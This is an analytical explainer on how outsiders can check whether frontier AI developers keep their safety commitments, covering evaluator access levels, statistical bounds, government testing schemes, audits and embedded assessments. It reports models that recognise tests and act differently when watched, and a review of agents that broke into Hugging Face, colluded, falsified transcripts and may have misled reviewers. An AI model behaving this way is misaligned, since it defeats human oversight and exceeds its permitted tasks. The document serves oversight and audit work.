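Developers choose which lapses to disclose, so the number of self-reports is a poor measure of how often they break their policies. A company that reports three missed deadlines may keep better records than one that reports none. Publicly criticising only the companies that disclose lapses would give the others a reason to stay quiet. For each self-report, the checker should record when the lapse happened, when the company noticed it and when it told the public. A company that finds its own mistakes within days has better internal checks than one that learns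 of them from a journalist.

In their main policies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to publish every lapse. Anthropic writes that it "may" give public notice of a serious one. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reported violations of its framework and to take corrective action on those it substantiates, but it does not mention publishing the results. A checker could ask OpenAI how many reports it received in the past year and how many it substantiated, and OpenAI could answer without revealing trade secrets.

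## Giving assessors access to the models

Answering some questions about compliance requires testing the model itself. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy but had no robust test for that ability. An assessor with access to the model could have looked for it independently.

How much an assessor can establish depends on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the assessor can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. A shortage of one can prevent the assessor from making full use of the others. An assessor with three days, for instance, will not get through a thousand pages of internal test results.

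### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three levels. Each level adds to the one before:

| Level | What the assessor can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black-box) | Send inputs, read outputs and written reasoning, switch safety filters off, and try versions without refusal training | The system prompt, the model's tools, dangerous topics in the training data, a list of safeguards and how well they perform, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
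| 2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on the assessor's own examples, see how probable each word of an answer was, and see how the filters responded | The methods behind the internal tests, and the settings used in the released product | At least 20 business days |
| 3 (white-box) | Examine and alter the model's internal states, and test the filters directly | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days |

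The levels suit different claims that a developer might make:

| Developer's claim | Level needed | How the assessor would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help with biological weapons | 1 | Send such requests and read the answers |
| The filters catch what refusal training misses | 1 | Repeat the requests with the filters on and off |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | 2 | Train it on relevant examples and see whether the ability appears |
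| The model does not hide its abilities or intentions | 3 | Look for signs of concealment in its internal states |
| The developer's own tests found no serious danger | 3 | Read the full reports and transcripts |

Testing a version without refusal training helps assessors tell whether a model lacks an ability or has been trained not to use it. If the ordinary version refuses to write attack code and the version without refusal training writes it well, the model has the ability and the safeguards are blocking it. If both fail, the ability may be missing, although a better prompt or further training might still bring it out.

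Word probabilities make rare failures easier to find. Suppose a model would begin a forbidden answer once in every 1,000 tries. An assessor who can only read outputs and asks 300 times has a 26% chance of seeing it happen:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

At level 2, the assessor can read the probability of those opening words after a single request.

At level 3, assessors can study activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Activations sometimes let them detect that a model is representing something as a lie, even if the answer looks harmless. Some flaws are very hard to find any other way, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues point out that even complete information about the training data would not make up for lacking this access.

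The European code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards in the code: level 1 to "best practice", level 2 to "the state of the art" and level 3 to "more innovative" methods. They suggest level 1 for minor updates, level 2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and level 3 for the largest jumps in ability or when the decision to release depends on the result. They acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

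### What assessors usually get

In January 2026, assessors usually had black-box access, limited information that they often could not verify, and days rather than weeks to test. That is less than level 1. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, roughly a quarter of the 20 business days that the European code treats as adequate for most tests. In that time, assessors can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

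The information assessors received could also be limited. When METR tested an OpenAI model, the company assured it that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could only report this assurance, not check it.

Developers have offered parts of level 2. OpenAI has let outsiders train models on their own data and see word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues found no case where an outside assessor used white-box access to a model whose weights the developer keeps private. They think developers could offer all of level 2 today. Their survey relies on public information, so some assessors may have had more access than it shows.

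A checker reading a system card should therefore look for the conditions of each outside test as well as its result. The statement "External testers found no serious risk" could be based on a month of testing an unrestricted model or three days of testing the finished product. If the card doesn't give the model version, the type of access and the length of the test, the checker can ask the assessor for these details as well as the developer.

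### What a clean test proves

Suppose an assessor tries 300 times to get forbidden help from a model and never succeeds. The model's true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, this gives a simple rule:

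p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. That may sound reassuring, but at a 1% failure rate the model would answer about 1,000 of every 100,000 forbidden requests. A persistent attacker does better still. Someone who makes 300 independent attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. That may be practical for automated prompts, but not for attacks that each take an expert an hour.

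A single failure takes much less arithmetic to interpret. If the assessor gets a working answer on the fifth attempt, that shows the safeguard can fail, and the developer can reproduce the attack to confirm it. Outside tests are therefore better at disproving a claim of safety than at establishing one.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 attempts are ten methods with 30 rewordings each, and the rewordings of a method tend to succeed or fail together, the assessor has closer to ten independent trials, and the bound is about 30%.

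The rule also doesn't cover attacks unlike the ones in the test. A model could refuse 300 blunt requests for malware and still comply with a skilled attacker every time. No number of blunt requests would have predicted the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex. An assessor who reports a bound should say what kinds of attack it covers and how much effort went into them.

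The bound also applies only to the version tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-day test, leaving the assessor with a version too different from the one the public gets. More training might weaken its refusals, or a new filter might strengthen its defences. The developer can give the assessor an exact identifier for the tested version and a list of later changes, and the assessor can repeat some of the trials after launch. If 60 repeats on the released model are all clean, they support a bound of 5% for that model, regardless of the results of the earlier 300 trials.

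### Models that recognise tests

Running more trials does not help if a model behaves well because it has noticed the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses this as its main argument for giving assessors more access. Apollo, which tests models for deception, notes that developers have reported models speculating during tests that they were being tested. These models include Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

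Apollo and OpenAI showed in an experiment that such suspicions can change behaviour. They edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it acted covertly. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An assessor with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it required editing the model's reasoning partway through.

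Reading the reasoning is not enough either, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Anthropic found written signs of test recognition in its Mythos Preview model 0.8% of the time, but it found unwritten signs 6.5% of the time when it examined the model's internal states. With a newer method that translates internal states into text, Anthropic found signs of unwritten recognition 16% of the time.

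Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The institute added that other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning, so assessors need access to both the reasoning and the models' internal states.

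Test recognition can greatly weaken a statistical bound. Suppose a model recognises 90% of an assessor's 300 trials and always behaves well when it does. (These figures are invented.) Only the other 30 trials say anything about ordinary use, so the bound rises from 1% to 10%:

3 / (300 × 0.10) = 10%

In practice the assessor seldom knows what share of the trials the model recognised, and so can't make the correction.

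Apollo Research wants assessors to have at least the raw written reasoning, model versions with fewer safeguards, the ability to train the model further, and access to activations. The first two belong to level 1 in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, further training to level 2, and full access to activations to level 3. Apollo also asks for steering, which means altering a model's internal states to change its behaviour. Anthropic used steering on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to suppress signs that the models recognised they were being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo argues that if a developer uses such a method in its own tests, outside assessors should get an equivalent unless the developer can show that the assessors don't need it.

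A checker can partly test whether a developer follows that rule. If a system card describes steering experiments by the company's staff but only conversations with the model by outsiders, the two groups probably did not have equal access.

Apollo goes further and says that assessors must assume test recognition materially affects every black-box result. This seems too strong for tests that find a problem. A model that writes working attack code has shown that it can do so, even if it recognised the test. The warning applies much better to tests that find no problem, particularly tests for deception. Apollo runs such tests itself and would benefit from the access it requests, but much of its evidence comes from developers' own experiments.

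### The risks of giving access

A serious objection developers have to deeper access is that every new way for an assessor to examine a model is also a way to steal or misuse it. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. With activations and related data, a skilled person might reconstruct some of the model's parameters or even its weights. A test of a developer's safeguards could then undermine the developer's promise to protect those weights.

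The tests themselves create some of the risk. A malicious assessor could use a version of the model without refusal training to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest assessor will collect working jailbreaks, which attackers could use if they leaked. Assessors who work for several companies might also unintentionally reveal one developer's methods to another.

Honest mistakes can also cause harm. An outside tester's misconfiguration led to an incident at Meta in August 2026. Confidentiality agreements and background checks do little to prevent such errors.

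Charnock and colleagues propose several protections, many of them borrowed from other industries. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let assessors run approved operations through a controlled interface. It can give them accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what their task requires, and log everything they do. For the most sensitive material, assessors can work in a supervised room on the developer's premises. Apollo Research similarly suggests protected and isolated test environments, but leaves the technical details for researchers to work out.

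These measures take staff time, and some of the technology is still awkward to use. Secure enclaves, for example, let an assessor run tests on a model without seeing its protected contents, but they require all parties to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless judge that existing safeguards can handle most of the risk at level 2. The risk at level 3 is harder to judge because outside assessors have little experience of working with private models at that level.

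Confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets, but depending on their wording, they could also stop an assessor from publishing an unwelcome result. The checker should ask whether the assessor could publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

### Testing by governments

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and a center in the US Commerce Department, test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The American center was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

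The American centre has become less useful to outside checkers. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. By November it had stopped publishing and had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that a White House office had recently begun informally supervising its staff. Critics worry that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. Without its reports, the public learns about its tests mainly from developers' system cards, and developers decide what those include.

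In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute new models before release, because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

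On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If a checker finds no British test of a model released during those weeks, that does not necessarily mean the developer wanted to avoid one.

### The American order of June 2026

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to create a separate, classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

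Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Developers also work with the government to choose partners for early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public launch. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September, partners could receive it on 1 October and the public might get it on 15 October, 44 days after the government did. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* makes the same point about the likely delay.

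Thirty calendar days is close to the European code's 20 business days, but the code sets a minimum for most tests, while the order sets a maximum. The American review also concentrates on cyber abilities, so a model could complete it without anyone checking the developer's promises about biological weapons or loss of control.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed on 3 August, without giving details, that the administration had finished the framework for the scheme. Two days later, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios also reported that nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them.

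Later attempts to learn more produced little. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, Conner still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

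The public therefore has the text of the order but not the threshold for coverage, the list of participants, the tests or the results.

### What "voluntary" leaves open

Trump's order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. He could not have imposed one by order alone because, as Just Security explains, the government would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new law. A developer that declines to take part does not violate the order.

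Declining could still have serious consequences. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them for nineteen days. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model more widely only after the administration had reportedly approved it.

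The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The think tank, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The two accounts could both be accurate, since a developer may have no legal duty to wait but still decide that refusing is too risky.

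De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, identifies what a published framework would have to settle:

- which abilities bring a model under review
- when the 30 days start, and what happens when they run out
- who chooses the organisations that get early access, and by what criteria
- how a developer can challenge a decision
- what the public will learn, and when

De Mooy reported in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access, under unpublished criteria. She does not object to security reviews before release, and she accepts that some technical details should stay classified. She notes that for decades American export rules set public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

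Because the scheme is voluntary, the lack of a government test doesn't show that a developer broke a commitment, unless the developer's own policy promised a test. A statement that a model "completed" the government's review would not show much either. The government might have had the model for two days or thirty, and if it found serious problems, the developer might not have fixed them. A checker can ask the developer which version it submitted, on what dates, for which risks and with what outcome. De Mooy argues that the technical findings of a review should stay secret, but not its existence, duration or outcome.

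## Letting outsiders review the company's conduct

Many commitments concern what the company's staff did, which testing a model doesn't show. In the hypothetical case described earlier, Google DeepMind let testers preview a model in March before finishing its assessment. Even if that broke its policy, the model would behave just as if the assessment had been on time. Reviewers could learn of the delay only from dated internal documents or from the people who approved the preview.

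Some risks also depend on how a company handles its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: whether a company's monitors cover every deployment of a model, and how the company responds when a model behaves worryingly.

A compliance review can uncover such facts because the company lets an independent reviewer read its records and question its staff. The review is still unintrusive if the company could have declined it. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. But employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements or stand to gain from a product launch. Private interviews and whistleblower protection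 make silence less likely.

### Choosing the terms of a review

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer, none of which has all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but, when the paper appeared in 2025, had never done a compliance review. Consultancies, AI audit firms, security firms and law firms lack other skills. Hiring two firms can combine their strengths, but it may then be unclear who is responsible for the conclusion.

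The reviewer also needs suitable evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort it into four kinds, which would reveal different things about the March preview:

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it could show about the preview |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Which body rules on exceptions |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails | Whether that body approved this one, and when |
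| Operational | Staff interviews, team messages, walkthroughs of a process | Whether staff waited for the approval or treated it as a formality |
| Technical | System logs, test results | When the testers first used the model, and when the assessment ran |

Structural evidence is easy to provide and reveals few secrets, but it mostly shows how a company intends to govern itself. The other kinds of evidence show more directly what happened, but they take more of the company's time and expose more sensitive material. One study found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

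A company can commission a review whenever it likes, at fixed intervals, or after an event such as a major release. If the company chooses the date, it can pick a quiet month. Fixed intervals prevent that but can leave long gaps. If an annual review ends on 1 February and the company breaks a commitment on 10 February, the next review is 356 days away.

After a review, the company might publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report. Nuclear power plants may announce that their industry association has reviewed them, but the results stay confidential. Such an announcement is weak evidence of compliance, since a company that failed its review could make the same one.

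The company must also decide whether to delay anything if a review finds that it isn't complying. It could delay nothing, or it could delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in key areas or in every area. Requiring compliance in every area could let a missing signature on a minor form block a release, even though it sounds safest.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. The smallest and largest compare as follows:

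| Choice | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with domain experts |
| Evidence | Structural only | All four kinds |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Test a comprehensive set of controls |
| Disclosure | A public statement that the review took place | A public summary, with detailed results for key stakeholders in private |
| Effect of a bad result | Delays nothing | Delays certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
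| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The middle package adds an evaluation firm, internal process documents and staff interviews, and the company publishes the overall result.

The minimalist review would probably not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The records that would settle it are OpenAI's earlier guidance to staff and the Safety Advisory Group's decision on the model, and a reviewer limited to organisation charts and board minutes might see neither. The middle package could give a reviewer access to both.

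Even a comprehensive review can miss a failure, because the reviewer tests only a random set of controls. Suppose a company has 40 controls, four of which do not work, and the reviewer tests ten. (These figures are invented.) The chance of missing all four is:

(36/40) × (35/39) × … × (27/31) ≈ 30%

Testing 20 controls would cut that chance to about 5%. A published summary should therefore give the number of controls the reviewer tested and the number that passed.

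### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much the reviewer took on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this:

| Level | What auditors examine | Confidence it supports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, using information the company provides | Limited, because much rests on the company's word | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
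| 2 | More non-public information and risks across the company | Greater, with less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions left untested | High, but short of ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The same range, with the fewest assumptions of all | Auditors can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

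The difference between the levels matters if a company is dishonest. Suppose staff finished an assessment on 20 March and dated it 28 February. An auditor at level 1 might accept the document. An auditor at level 2 might compare it with emails or logs and notice the problem, but could still miss the false date if the company had altered those too. Only at level 4 could the auditor rule out such deception.

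The levels measure the strength of the evidence, not how well the company behaved. A level 2 audit that finds three breaches gives readers good reason to believe the breaches happened. A checker who sees a company advertise its level should also look for what the audit concluded.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation, including information security and internal deployment. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding that monitors cover all of a company's AI agents should lapse if the company starts running agents on a new system that has no monitors.

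Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work if companies adopted its proposals. That is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but the paper also openly states that nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

### Assessors who work inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outsiders access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first one. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An outsider with access only to the model could not have tested that system.

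Working on site also makes it easier for assessors to follow up on unexpected findings. If they find a gap in a log, they can ask the engineer responsible the same afternoon. But they may come across secrets unrelated to their work, and staff have to spend time helping them.

Charnock and colleagues discuss seven choices in setting up outside assessments: what assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, the terms that govern their work, what they publish and where they take serious concerns. They recommend that assessors start with how the developer monitors and restricts its internal agents, and whether models behave as the developer intends. Assessors should work continuously, have the same access as employees doing similar work, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A developer that refuses a request for information should tell the assessor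 why.

Two developers have begun such arrangements since September. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One is Apollo Research, which will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine their developer's control during training, testing and internal use.

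Apollo's team has "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give them. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House plan it signed, and Mowshowitz thinks that claim is plausible. A checker would therefore list the pledge and the White House commitment separately.

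Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments by outsiders with access to a company "may not amount to much" if the assessors have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

An embedded assessor may see far more than someone reading system cards, but the arrangement is still unintrusive if the developer agreed to it and can end it. Some options Charnock and colleagues discuss come close to being intrusive. A developer that allows unannounced visits has agreed to them in general but cannot refuse a particular one. When assessors are allowed to take unresolved concerns to a government body, their reports could lead officials to use powers that the assessors lack.

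The arrangement becomes intrusive once the law takes away the developer's right to refuse, as it does for nuclear plants and banks in the United States. Illinois partly removed that right with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Developers cannot refuse the audit, though they still hire the auditor themselves.

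### The review of the Hugging Face break-in

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, sets out the terms:

| Term | What the reviewers had |
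|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, on the models involved, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether the test contributed |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI, with nearly all transcripts from 7 July or later |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits |
| Records | More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning |
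| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Access withheld | The main model involved, and direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |

The reviewers concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about how OpenAI would score their test, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

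The original plan was for two days on site. At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set.

The reviewers then tested how complete the new set was by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Other reviewers could copy this method, because a company that leaves something out of one set of records may have left traces of it in another.

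METR also described the limits of its review. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the reviewers found were small experiments, but the reviewers could not rule out better-hidden ones. Nobody could read so much material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

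The review examined how the agents behaved. Its agreed scope excluded some questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The review therefore cannot show whether OpenAI followed its safety framework, although the reviewers had the kind of access that a compliance review would need.

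### The dispute over one week of data

On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about the review. In the letter, released by his office (2026), he cited New York Times reporting that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the reviewers anything they requested, and wanted answers by 24 September.

The description of the data is close to METR's own. The official period was 18 days, but almost all the transcripts came from the last seven. OpenAI's timeline of the wider episode runs from 12 May, when an agent first left a message for others, to 19 July, when a security alert led to an investigation. That is 69 days, so the transcripts covered about a tenth of it:

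7 / 69 ≈ 10%

However, those seven days included the whole attack on Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July, so they were a reasonable basis for explaining it. They were too short a period for judging whether the attack belonged to a longer pattern, and the agreed scope excluded that question. Blumenthal had reason to ask about a longer pattern, since other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

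METR's account is weaker evidence that OpenAI withheld what the reviewers asked for. METR wrote that the company was "very forthcoming" and shared more data when METR asked. The reviewers could not use the main model, but OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

OpenAI had published its version two weeks before the letter, on the same day as METR's report. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the review as an independent investigation of "model alignment issues". That description is accurate, and the scope it gives is narrower than an audit of the company's conduct. OpenAI also admits failures that the reviewers had not been asked to examine. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for one another, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. The monitors that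 OpenAI used on much of its other internal work were also not running on these tests.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests and training in which its more capable models use tools. It says that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not check this claim or see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. An outsider would need to know whether the advisers validated the claim about monitoring before giving it more weight than any other self-report.

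### Who chooses, pays, sets the scope and controls publication

The review at OpenAI shows why a checker should ask four questions about any assessor's independence:

| Question | The review at OpenAI | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor? | OpenAI decided to bring in METR and Redwood | Standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient assessor |
| Who paid? | Nobody paid a fee, but OpenAI gave free use of its models | Payment that does not depend on the result, from a client the assessor can afford to lose |
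| Who set the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | The assessor can widen the scope when something unexpected appears |
| Who could block publication? | OpenAI could remove non-public information | A narrow right to redact secrets, with the assessor in control of the rest |

OpenAI had a broad right to redact the report, but METR partly compensated by stating at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't see the missing material, but they have METR's judgement of whether it matters. Charnock and colleagues recommend that every report include such a statement.

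Financial ties are the usual worry, since an auditor that depends on a large client has a reason to please it. Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. A checker could ask Accenture, for instance, what other business it does with Anthropic.

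An assessor that takes no fee can still feel pressure if it needs the company's permission to return. METR took no fee, but it disclosed in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions.

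Contracts can reduce this pressure by settling the terms before anyone knows the findings. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a public body to oversee the auditors.

Anthropic has proposed putting similar terms into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June 2026 proposal, under which evaluators would read the unredacted risk report and publish any disagreement with its main claims. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review.

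### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and they must reach their conclusions free of the company's control. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest.

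The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct covered audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not seek a job with a company they are auditing, take on an audit if their interests would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or punish employees for whistleblowing. The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors.

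SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a large developer follows its safety framework would probably count as a covered audit, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. If so, an organisation like METR might have to register before conducting such a review.

Neither law requires AI developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 expressly allows developers to operate without hiring a verification organisation or having an audit, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The clearest contrast is Illinois, where annual audits are mandatory, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third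 party AI auditors* (2026) mentions.

Industry groups opposed both bills. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechCA called an earlier version of AB 1405 premature, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made a similar objection to SB 813 two weeks before the governor signed it. It argued that California was creating a class of approved auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit, and that methods of auditing AI are still developing. It added that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors, so the state's approval could make weak auditors seem credible.

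The complaint about experience is fair, though the agency could address it when it writes the criteria. The argument about timing is weaker. There is a good case for vetting auditors before a state requires audits, because developers would otherwise have to hire whoever was available. The alliance prefers risk management programmes and impact assessments, but a company can carry out both by itself, so outsiders would have to rely on its word.

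The alliance also warned that voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met an identified standard is relevant to the case but does not decide it. Companies might therefore commission audits to protect themselves in court. The alliance asked lawmakers to add that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The final law says only that failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, so a developer that declines an audit may still have to explain that choice in court.

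## What these checks miss, inside companies and between states

A checker can compare a developer's policy with everything the company has published, find no breach, and still learn very little. How much a checker learns from a clean result depends on how likely the check was to catch a breach.

### The weight of a clean result

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has broken a commitment. A review of its public documents would catch 30% of breaches, and would wrongly flag 5% of developers that had kept their promises. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) If the review finds nothing, the chance of a breach falls only slightly:

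0.20 × 0.70 / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 16%

A check that catches 90% of breaches would lower it much further:

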